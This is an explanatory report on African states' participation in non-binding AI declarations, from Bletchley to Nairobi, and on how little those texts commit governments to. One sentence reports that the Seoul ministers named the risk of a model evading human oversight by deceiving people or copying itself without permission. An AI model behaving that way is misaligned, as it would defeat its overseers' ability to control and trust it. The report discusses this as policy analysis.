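# African governments and non-binding AI declarations: what they have signed and what it has changed

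## Non-binding declarations and the African bodies that sign them

Since 2023, African governments have joined a series of international declarations on artificial intelligence (AI). Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit in November 2023. Statements from AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and in April 2025 a summit in Kigali, the Rwandan capital, issued the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which lists 52 states. All of these texts are non-binding declarations, which state governments' shared aims or intentions but create no duty under international law. A signatory here is any government or organisation listed as a supporter, whether or not anyone physically signed.

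Much of this diplomacy concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. When a government without a frontier AI company signs a statement on AI, the legal effect is fairly clear. The practical effect is harder to determine and depends partly on who signed and what that person or body controls at home.

How hard a declaration is to carry out also depends on a government's resources. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but, as of April 2025, less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, an account of the Kigali summit by CIPESA, an African digital-policy group. Only 5% of the continent's AI specialists can get the computing power they need for complex work. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* puts Africa's share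 of the world's data centres at 2%, but this seems to be a count of sites rather than capacity. Promising to test frontier models costs a government little if it has none to test, but building the computing infrastructure it has promised is very expensive.

### Treaties and political declarations

A treaty is an agreement that states intend to be legally binding under international law, and this intention matters more than the title or the ceremony. The International Law Commission, the United Nations expert body that works on codifying international law, is drafting conclusions on agreements that lack this intention. The chair of its drafting committee presented the first five in June 2026. Fife (2026) explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that the committee has in mind a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any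 rights or obligations" under international law. To distinguish these agreements from treaties, the committee changed the vocabulary so that governments joining one are "participants" rather than "parties" and "adopt" the text rather than "conclude" it.

If the participants state in a text that it is not legally binding, that normally settles its status. It may not if other provisions suggest the text is binding, such as a clause on settling legal disputes. Where the text is silent, the committee would have readers weigh several elements together, including the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later conduct. Some members wanted a firmer rule, a presumption that an express non-binding clause is decisive, and others opposed it. The list of indicators is still to come, so the conclusions remain provisional.

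A document's title alone does little to show whether it is binding, and two of the cases Fife cited on this point are African. Somalia and Kenya signed a memorandum of understanding about their maritime boundary, a title diplomats often choose for non-binding texts, but in 2017 the International Court of Justice held that it was a binding treaty. In 2025, in a dispute between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, the Court held that a document Gabon relied on as the "Bata Convention" did not have the force of a treaty. The AI declarations are more clearly non-binding, because governments issued them at summits as political texts and did not send them home for ratification.

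Ratification is the main difference between the two procedures. In a typical multilateral treaty, negotiators adopt a text and governments then sign it. Signing usually does not bind a state to carry out the treaty, only to refrain from defeating its purpose in the meantime. The state commits itself by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and depositing a document to that effect with whoever keeps the treaty. The treaty takes effect only once enough states have done the same, and it binds only those that ratified or later acceded. If one of them breaks it, the others have a legal right to demand that the breach stop and that the offender make good the damage. They can go to court if both sides have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

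A declaration has none of these stages. A government can join in an afternoon and later drop the commitment by not acting on it. Other governments may complain, or be slower to offer money and invitations, but they have no legal claim against it.

The words "as such" in the committee's definition still allow for some legal effects. A non-binding agreement can help a court interpret a binding treaty, and it can have legal effects inside a country if domestic law provides for them. Participants also remain subject to international law, regardless of what they have promised about AI.

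### The Malabo Convention

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, has a binding treaty in a neighbouring field, the AU Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, usually called the Malabo Convention. It covers electronic commerce, data protection, cybersecurity and cybercrime. A state that ratifies it commits to bringing national law into line with the shared standards. The convention's history gives a sense of how much more time and effort a binding treaty takes than a declaration.

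The AU's heads of state adopted the text in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014. It needed fifteen ratifications to enter into force. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth on 9 May 2023, and the treaty took effect after a thirty-day wait, on 8 June 2023, almost nine years after its adoption (Power Law Africa, *African Union*, 2023). EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* noted that Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia were not among the fifteen.

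The most recent count, from Youth Democracy Cohort's campaign page *The Malabo Convention* (2026), is 20 ratifications out of 55 states. The African Union's official status list from July 2024 (African Union, 2024) has 16, but it is more informative because it records signatures and ratifications separately. Of the 21 states that had signed by then, 13 had not ratified, including Benin and Guinea-Bissau, which had signed nine years earlier, in January 2015. Another eight states had become parties without any recorded signature. The remaining 26 had neither signed nor become parties, including Equatorial Guinea, which hosted the convention's adoption.

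The three African states that joined the Bletchley Declaration are at different stages with the Malabo Convention. Rwanda signed the Convention in April 2019, ratified it that November and deposited the ratification a week later. Nigeria signed in January 2024 but had not ratified it by July. Kenya had neither signed nor ratified. Yet all three joined Bletchley at a single summit. The number of governments that sign a declaration is therefore weak evidence of how many would accept a binding duty on the same subject. The same caution applies to the 52 states listed on the Africa Declaration, given that Malabo has 20 ratifications.

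Ratifying the binding Convention does not guarantee that a government will change its policy, and governments can legislate without ratifying it. Critics cited by Youth Democracy Cohort complain that the Convention has no mechanism for monitoring whether states implement it. Many African states have passed data-protection and cybercrime laws without waiting for it. Kenya has had a data-protection statute since 2019 and Nigeria since 2023. In October 2025 the vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights was still pressing governments to ratify the Convention, as allAfrica's *Gambia* reported.

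### Who speaks for African states

Under the general law of treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit a country by virtue of their office. A minister for information and communications technology (ICT), who usually holds the AI portfolio, needs written authority to sign a treaty. International law requires no such authority for a non-binding statement, and countries often have few domestic rules on signing one. Fife noted that many states have no internal regulations on how bodies below the level of the state enter such agreements, and that some of those bodies have done so without authorisation.

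Ministers still have the most direct influence on policy of any signatories, since they run departments and draft national strategies. But legislation generally has to go through parliament, and funding through the finance ministry and the budget. An ICT minister's signature is therefore good evidence of what the ICT ministry wants, but weaker evidence of what the treasury will fund.

**The African Union.** The Assembly of heads of state and government is the AU's supreme organ. It decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The Executive Council, made up of ministers, ranks below the Assembly. It prepares the Assembly's business and adopts many policies itself. The AU Commission in Addis Ababa is the secretariat.

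The Assembly can do more than issue declarations. An earlier edition of the African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council*, which the Assembly has since revised, set out the forms its decisions could take. Regulations applied in every member state. Directives bound states to an objective but let them choose how to meet it. Recommendations, declarations, resolutions and opinions were "not binding" and were meant to guide governments and bring their views closer together. A state that failed to carry out a regulation or directive faced sanctions, which could go as far as cutting its transport and communication links with other members.

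The AU has mostly used non-binding instruments on AI. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge examined 99 AU documents bearing on AI and found that, apart from the 2024 continental strategy and a handful of directives, most were broader digital policies or communiqués, with non-binding mandates and overlapping drafts. The AU's Peace and Security Council adopted a further communiqué on AI in April 2026, and by May the AU had named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, its Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* questioned whether the AU has the institutions to turn that appointment into enforceable policy. AU meetings routinely produce declarations. The Assembly's February 2026 summit produced 18, along with 39 decisions, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *AU Summit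 2026* (2026).

The Commission has the least formal power of the three organs but probably does the most work on AI. It drafts texts, convenes experts, looks for donors and represents the AU abroad, but it cannot make national policy. Its name on a summit statement shows that the secretariat supports the text but does not mean that the 55 governments have joined it. The Institute for Security Studies' *PSC Report 185* credits African states with real coordination on climate finance and on buying Covid-19 vaccines, but calls their common positions uneven, with unity strongest on symbolic and governance questions.

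Regional economic communities are blocs of neighbouring states, such as the East African Community and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). They are more closely tied to national law than the African Union is, and some have adopted legal instruments on digital matters. In 2010, four years before the Malabo Convention, ECOWAS adopted a Supplementary Act on personal data protection to harmonise its members' rules.

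East African Community ministers for science, ICT, education and Community affairs adopted a declaration on AI in Kigali on 1 April 2026, Benamara (2026) reported in *East African Community Unveils Regional Framework to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence Development*. A regional AI strategy is taking longer. It needs formal adoption by a council of the responsible ministers, and Whitehead (2026) reported in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* that ministers still had only a draft before them in mid-November.

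**Smart Africa**, which is easy to confuse with the AU, is an alliance of about 40 African governments, with companies and donors, that coordinates digital policy. It began in Kigali in 2013, when seven states (Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso) adopted a manifesto (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, 2025). It had no treaty in force until 2023, when Rwanda became the fifth member to ratify its founding agreement. The alliance, which had 37 member states at that point, says this made it an international organisation (Smart Africa, *5 Heads of States including a King, 44 ministers*, 2023).

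Smart Africa's board had 42 African heads of state by November 2025, according to 35Nord's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a statement about the alliance's new advisory body on AI. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda chairs the board, which also includes the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, the head of the UN's telecommunication agency and private-sector representatives. This membership gives the alliance a lot of political weight, and its founding treaty gives it legal standing, but it influences national AI policy through persuasion, projects and partners' money. It has no equivalent of the AU's regulations and directives.

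Rwanda's ICT ministry and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a technology-policy centre in Kigali, hosted the summit that issued the Africa Declaration. The AU Assembly did not adopt the declaration at one of its own sessions, so the AU's process for following up decisions, which may be weak anyway, does not automatically cover it.

### The Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's main text on AI is its non-binding *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which the Executive Council adopted in Accra on 18–19 July 2024. It has five focus areas: using AI for development, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment, and cooperating within Africa and beyond. These are divided into fifteen action areas, from datasets and school curricula to technical safety standards. The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030, with governance frameworks, national strategies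 and fundraising in 2025–2026, a review in 2027, and core projects from 2028. The Commission's tasks include a five-year implementation plan and an annual conference on AI safety and security. Member states are to write national AI strategies, raise domestic funding and develop rules for advanced systems, and they have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the continental text into national policy. The drafters also wanted an instrument on cross-border data transfers in line with the Malabo Convention, which most member states have not ratified. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, sees the strategy as partly a diplomatic tool that helps African states settle shared priorities before global negotiations reach their final stages. When the Council adopted the strategy, only Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal had stand-alone AI strategies.

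## How African governments came to join each AI declaration

The African Union adopted its Continental AI Strategy through an organ in which every member state has a seat. For a summit declaration, by contrast, the host's officials decide whom to invite, circulate a draft, take comments from capitals and settle the wording, usually before the ministers arrive. They then publish the text with a list of supporters, and may add names for months afterwards. An African government that is missing from a list may therefore have objected to the text, or may never have been invited.

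Hosts also use different terms for a declaration's supporters. The official copy of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists them under the words "The countries represented were". The list includes the European Union because a closing note extends the word "countries" to international organisations. The official copy has no signatures, although news reports at the time said the three African governments had signed it. France later called its declaration's supporters "signatories", and India called its own "endorsing" countries.

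Governments can join the Bletchley Declaration late with very little effort. On 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, New Zealand's government declared that it was joining, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued New Zealand's government declaration on joining Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*. The UK government added a line to the official copy. When it updated the document in February 2025, the document showed no African government joining late.

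### African states on each list

The counts below for Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi come from lists that governments published. The Seoul lists are in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Paris list is in the *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), from the Élysée, the French president's office, and the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same names in English. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the longest New Delhi list. The count for the Africa Declaration comes from AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a trade-show organiser's copy of the text from the Rwandan hosts.

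| Text | States listed | African states | African organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28, plus New Zealand from October 2024 | 3: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | None |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 | None | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | 3: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | None |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | 7: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa | African Union Commission |
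| Africa Declaration, April 2025 | 52 | 52: every AU member except the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic | African Union, Smart Africa |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 | 12: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | None |

The number of African states on the summit statements quadrupled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but the lists also more than tripled in length, so the African share of countries rose only from 11% to 13%. African states make up 28% of the UN's members.

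Few governments have joined consistently. Kenya and Rwanda are on every list except the Seoul leaders' list. Nigeria joined at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and Kigali but is not on the New Delhi list. South Africa and Djibouti, which both signed in Paris, are also missing from the New Delhi list. Fifteen African states have joined at least one of the summit statements. Another 38, most of the continent's states, appear only on the Africa Declaration. The Democratic Republic of Congo is on none of the lists.

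### Invitations to Bletchley and Seoul

Britain kept the guest list for the Bletchley summit short. The technology news site DIGIT listed the confirmed African attendees as Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body not named in the declaration. An academic commentary, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), called the summit remarkable for including low- and middle-income countries, among them Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

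It is less clear why Britain picked these three. Rwanda is the easiest to explain, because it had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023 and set aside about $76.5 million to carry it out over five years, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*. Quenum (2023) pointed out in *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities* that Kenya and Nigeria had no strategy, so a finished one cannot have been a condition. But Nigeria's digital economy minister, Bosun Tijani, had announced plans for a strategy in August 2023, and in October the government launched grants for 45 AI start-ups and researchers.

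Condia also noted that all three ranked among the ten African governments most ready for AI, but the other seven did not attend. Britain was seeking African partners on AI that week, when it announced a programme to pay for university training, support African model-builders and help governments manage AI risks. That does not explain the guest list, and neither Quenum nor Condia quoted a British official on how the government chose whom to invite. If Britain did favour governments already active on AI, its invitations produced some of the selection effect (the tendency of governments already planning a policy to be the ones that sign).

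James (2023), reporting for Reuters on the opening day, noted that South Africa, one of the continent's largest economies, was absent from the declaration, but gave no reason. DIGIT did not list South Africa among the confirmed attendees either, so it probably had no delegation there to refuse the text. Britain may not have invited South Africa, or South Africa may have declined. A general reluctance to sign AI declarations probably does not explain its absence, because it joined the Paris statement fifteen months later.

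The Seoul summit had separate meetings for leaders and ministers. On 21 May 2024, leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU agreed a declaration, with an annex on cooperation in AI safety science. Ministers from 27 countries agreed a separate statement the next day, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part only at this level. They were included largely because of Bletchley. The ministers' list is the Bletchley list without Brazil, China and Ireland and with Mexico and New Zealand. A government could attend without being listed, as China did. Its officials took part in person, according to the UK government's press release from the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

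France and India invited far more governments, and many of them did not join. Over 100 countries had participants at the Paris summit, and 58 signed. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*, and 90 endorsed the text. Absence from these two lists is therefore better evidence of reluctance than absence from the Bletchley list, but it is still weak evidence for any one state. Nigeria, for example, may be missing from the New Delhi list because it disliked the text or because its officials did not clear it in time.

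### Who shaped the drafts

The best record of how governments cleared one of these drafts comes from the European Union. Its member states had to agree to the Paris statement before the European Commission could endorse it on the Union's behalf. Every delegation voted in favour in a written procedure that opened on 5 February 2025 and closed, after two extensions, on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). In a reservation, Italy said it had too few details about a planned platform for public-interest AI and would decide later whether to join.

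On 7 February, three days before the summit opened, officials sent the delegations the text again with a small change to the title (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). An African minister who wanted different wording would have had little chance of getting it in Paris. Any African influence on the text had to come earlier, from officials responding to drafts.

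Some African priorities reached the Paris text. The drafters acknowledged the AU's Continental AI Strategy alongside the work of the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and they looked ahead to the Kigali summit. A footnote lists Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria among the nine founding members of the platform that Italy was unsure about. Those three governments had presumably discussed the plan with France beforehand. This is the strongest sign of African involvement in any of the four summits' texts, though it does not show that an African official wrote a particular line.

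There is less evidence that African governments shaped the Bletchley declaration. Britain published it on the summit's opening day, so Tijani's speech there almost certainly came too late to affect it. The text includes a passage on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which would have suited Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. But it would also have suited Brazil, India and Indonesia, and British officials could have added it without prompting. The Seoul ministers' statement has similar passages, and it is just as unclear who prompted them. South Korea and Britain co-chaired that summit, and the statement came out on the day the ministers met.

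India's influence on the New Delhi text shows in the Sanskrit motto in its first line and the seven "chakras", or pillars, that organise it. Twelve African governments endorsed the text, but the drafters named no African strategy or institution, referring only to "existing international and other initiatives".

The Africa Declaration was the only one of these texts whose drafting was run by African organisations. Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, worked with Smart Africa and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution to coordinate contributions from more than 50 countries, according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025). The Gates Foundation supported the launch. The preamble reflects these origins by aligning the text with the AU strategy, Smart Africa's own AI blueprint, the AU's data policy framework and the Malabo Convention.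 It is unclear how much each government contributed. The Star's article promotes Qhala's part in the work, and its figure of "50+ countries" is so close to the final 52 that it may only count the states that ended up on the list.

### Why the totals differ

News reports and official copies give different numbers of signatories for the Paris, New Delhi and Kigali declarations, mostly because people counted at different times or counted organisations as countries.

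**Paris.** The same seven African states appear in both the early English and the French signatory lists of the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The English list has 73 numbered entries, but it includes Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and mixes governments with UN bodies, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face. The French list has 60 entries: 58 states, the EU and the AU Commission.

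Some sources give higher figures. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* lists 63 signatories, 61 of them countries, while *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 61 "countries and regional blocs". Late additions could explain part of the gap. The Élysée had told reporters that more countries might sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). If Climate Action's figure is right, three countries joined after the 60-name list, and the African count of seven could be slightly low.

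**New Delhi.** The Indian government was still collecting endorsements as the summit ended. India's IT minister put the total at 86 countries and two international organisations, but Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives it as 88 countries in its headline. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Ministry of External Affairs now lists 92, after adding Colombia. Two of the 92 are organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The twelve African states among the 92 were already on an earlier list of 89 names, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

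**Kigali.** The Star reported 54 signatories, which is the 52 states plus the AU and Smart Africa. The law firm Deneys gave 52 countries in *A is for Africa*. Werner (2025), in *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund*, wrote that all 55 AU members had endorsed the text, which the list contradicts. A likely source of the mistake is the AU's name on the list, which is easy to read as covering all its members.

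Tanzania and Congo are the two African UN member states missing from the Kigali list. The hosts' event page, C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025), lists Tanzania's education minister among the featured speakers, so Tanzania was evidently in contact with the organisers. It endorsed the New Delhi text ten months after the summit. Congo may have stayed away because it was in a severe diplomatic crisis with Rwanda in early 2025 over the M23 rebellion in eastern Congo.

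It is uncertain whether a minister from each of the 52 states personally signed the declaration. It ends with wording borrowed from treaties, in which "the undersigned ministers and officials, duly authorized to that effect" sign it, but the list that follows contains only states and organisations, with no ministers' names or signatures. CADE, a civil-society digital-policy project, reports in *The Africa Declaration on AI* that "delegates" signed the declaration at the summit. The New Times, in *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*, describes Crystal Rugege, the head of the Rwandan centre, unveiling it.

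These accounts are compatible, since some ministers may have signed in Kigali while other governments sent their agreement by letter or email. The organisers' list records 52 governments as supporting the text, but it does not show which ministry agreed in each country or whether anyone with control over the budget was involved.

### Texts adopted by the whole UN membership

All 193 UN member states, 54 of them African, can negotiate and vote on General Assembly resolutions, and no host decides who takes part. A resolution is an act of the whole Assembly. The Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024. It did so by consensus, meaning no state asked for a vote. That September, it adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that includes AI governance. In the Compact, members committed to setting up an international scientific panel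 on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Participants in Paris reaffirmed both commitments five months later.

The Compact therefore has no list of signatories. Congo and Tanzania had the same standing in its adoption as Kenya and Rwanda, and so did the dozens of African states that have never joined a summit statement. This gives the Compact a stronger claim to represent the continent than a text with three or twelve African supporters. It is less useful for distinguishing between governments, because a state can let a consensus resolution pass without having any plans for AI, whereas a state that joined the New Delhi text had to send its agreement to the Indian government.

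## What the AI summit statements ask of signatories

A government that sends its agreement to a summit host accepts a statement of a few pages, and how much it has promised depends largely on the verbs. Governments that "commit" to something promise more than those that "resolve" or "plan" to do it, and those that "recognise" or "take note of" something promise very little. Phrases such as "as appropriate" weaken a promise further. To hold a government to a clause later, others also need to know who was to act, what they were to do, by when, and who would check.

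No clause in the four summit statements meets all of these conditions. Nor does any clause in the AI section of the declaration that France and African governments adopted in Nairobi in May 2026.

| Text | Firmest clause on governments | Deadline | Body or sum for developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks | None | None |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "Plan" to identify thresholds for severe risk | Proposals before the Paris summit | None |
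| Paris, 2025 | Reaffirm a commitment to start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | None | A platform for public-interest AI, with no sum |
| New Delhi, 2026 | "Take note of" voluntary charters and platforms | None | Voluntary platforms, with no sum |
| Nairobi (AI section), 2026 | "Commit to" twelve aims | None | None |

The table has no column for who checks compliance because none of the texts assigns that job to anyone. The Paris statement comes closest. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, signatories look ahead to four later meetings, starting with the Kigali summit, "to follow up on our commitments".

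### Bletchley: cooperation and "respective" policies

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to work together on AI risks in general, intensify their cooperation on frontier AI, support an international network of research on frontier safety, and keep a global dialogue going. Their agenda for frontier risk covered developing a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", though approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. The only date it gives for future action is 2024, when the governments look forward to meeting again.

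The declaration places its strongest expectations on companies. It says developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including by testing and evaluating them. The governments also encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The companies were not parties to the declaration, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda could regulate almost none of them.

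It is hard to see what Kenya could do that would break the clause on risk-based policies. If it adopted no AI policy for several years, officials could reply that they were still building one, since the clause sets no date. (In July 2026 a technical committee was still developing Kenya's AI policy, according to the biography of committee member Orembo in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026).) If Kenya adopted a policy that covered data protection and automated lending but not frontier models, it could point to the word "respective" and to its national circumstances, since no company builds frontier models there. If it declined to share information with the other governments, the words "collaborating as appropriate" would allow that.

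Kenya would probably have to act deliberately to contradict the declaration, such as by forbidding its own agencies to study frontier risks. Even then, no body would have the authority to rule that Kenya had broken it. If the declaration had committed each government to publish a policy on frontier AI by the end of 2024 and send it to the next summit's hosts, Kenya could have broken that commitment by missing the date.

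### Seoul: a deadline for proposals

Six months later, ministers described the dangers in much more detail in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They wrote that a model could pose severe risks by helping non-state actors develop or acquire chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

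The ministers then recognised two roles for themselves. The first was to promote outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", but no such models were being developed in Kenya, Nigeria or Rwanda. The second was to establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their countries. This role does apply to the three African governments, because people in Lagos can use much the same chatbots as people in London. Recognising these roles did not commit the ministers to perform them by any particular date.

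Only one clause has a deadline. Ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. This is still a weak promise, since the governments could have met it with a draft that nobody adopted, and the statement does not say who should write it. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

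AI companies made a firmer promise at the same summit. Sixteen of them committed to publish their own policies on dangerous capabilities before the France summit, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Outsiders could check whether each company had published its policies by then.

The ministers used the word "committed" four times, all in the passages on innovation and inclusion and none in the passage on safety. They were committed to promoting AI education and capacity-building, which would help narrow the gaps between countries. On joint research and training with developing countries, they only recognised "the need to strengthen international cooperation". They named no budget or institution for either.

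They also planned to share good practice and testing data through their AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. African signatories had no such institutes, so the alternative mattered to them. The ministers recognised that testing methods should take account of the world's cultures and languages, but did not say who would develop those methods.

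### Paris: a platform without a budget

The Paris statement mostly records what happened at the summit and lists priorities, the first of which is reducing digital divides. The signatories said it was urgent to help developing countries build AI capacity, and they announced the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, whose founding members include Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The platform is meant to support technical assistance and capacity-building projects in areas including data, computing power, talent and finance. It is the first body named in the summit statements that has a remit to help close the gap. The statement does not give the platform's budget, set a start date for any project or assign any government a share of the work.

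Safety takes up one short paragraph of the statement. The signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and said they would "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and continue work on transparency. They did not mention frontier models or catastrophic harm. A note at the top of the English copy on Digital Watch, a digital-policy website, limits the statement to civil uses of AI, so governments made no commitments on military systems.

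Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Britain had started the series of summits fifteen months earlier, and the United States is home to many of the companies that the Bletchley governments had singled out. The two governments were among those best placed to act on frontier AI, though signing would have committed them to little on that subject.

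### New Delhi: taking note

The United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, as did China, Russia and Iran. The text is easy to endorse. The copy published by India's Ministry of External Affairs uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its participants "take note of" something six times, a phrase that signals neither approval nor disapproval in UN resolutions. The declaration omits the Paris statement's references to human rights, gender equality and market concentration, and its commitment to the UN dialogue and scientific panel. These omissions may have made it easier for the two countries to join, but the wording alone cannot show why they changed course.

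The summit's main offer to poorer countries was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources. It came from a working group of more than 30 countries that India, Egypt and Kenya co-chaired, according to NDTV's *Democratising Artificial Intelligence*. The governments that endorsed the summit's final declaration took note of the charter "as a voluntary and non-binding framework". The notes to a podcast by Singh and Garg (2026), *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, overstate its status by describing it as "a collective commitment" that the declaration adopted.

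The same working group produced MAITRI, a platform to connect governments and researchers with computing power, data and models, but the declaration does not name it. Garg, the Indian official who chaired the group, said the real work was only beginning. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, paired the declaration with a "$200 billion boost" in the headline, but the declaration contains no sum of money.

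The vocabulary of the statements has changed since Bletchley. The word "risk", or a variant of it, appears more than fifteen times in the Bletchley text and more than twenty in the Seoul ministers' statement. It appears once in Paris, in the line about information integrity, and not at all in New Delhi, where participants wrote of "potential security aspects" and of industry's voluntary measures. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes the series as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI to AI's real-world impact.

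The later statements came closer to African governments' own priorities, but their promises were no firmer. In 2023 the signatories welcomed policies that "could help developing countries" build capacity, and by 2026 they could point to several named platforms. No statement in the series, however, commits a stated amount of money or sets a date for delivering anything to a developing country.

### The AI section of the Nairobi declaration

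President William Ruto of Kenya and President Emmanuel Macron of France co-hosted the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi, where participants adopted *The Africa Forward 2026 Summit Declaration* on 12 May 2026. It covers eleven subjects, from farming to debt, and has one section on digital technology and AI. The declaration identifies its supporters only as representatives of "African nations" and the French Republic, so it is less useful than the other texts for working out which governments agreed to what.

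Participants in the Africa Forward Summit "commit to" twelve aims, which is stronger wording than in the New Delhi text. The aims include supporting African language models and local datasets, attracting investment in regional data centres and computing capacity, and keeping more data ownership and processing in African hands. The declaration ties these aims to the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which the New Delhi text does not mention. The last aim is a "third path" for Africa, with more strategic autonomy and less dependence on "concentrated technological power". *The Tech Ambitions Inside the Africa Forward Summit Declaration* (Ngugi, 2026) interprets this as a path between the American and Chinese technology systems, though the declaration names neither country.

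Frontier risk reappears here, but with a different meaning. Participants promised more cooperation on "frontier and socio-technical risks", giving as examples misinformation, disinformation, online manipulation, AI-generated abuse and cyber-enabled harms. The examples do not include biological weapons or loss of human control, the two dangers that ministers had named in Seoul.

None of the twelve AI commitments includes a sum, a date or a responsible ministry. Ngugi noted that it was unclear how governments would protect African creative work from AI, and that a political commitment is a long way from a working set of African language models. The finance annexes are more specific. In them, participants welcomed a €100 million operation between the West African Development Bank and Proparco, a French development lender, and a local-currency borrowing programme of up to $500 million. They also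 asked France and Kenya to raise Africa's concerns about global economic imbalances at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026. That request specifies who should act, where and when, so anyone could check a month later whether they had done it.

### The dispute over frontier risk

More than 100 organisations and experts criticised the Bletchley summit's agenda before it opened. On 30 October 2023, they wrote to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, calling the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI, as quoted by UNI Global Union, an international union federation that signed the letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that they also objected that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Some campaigners who attended the summit made a similar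 point two days later. In CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), they urged governments to regulate well-established harms first, including those from software that manages workers and automated decisions about social benefits.

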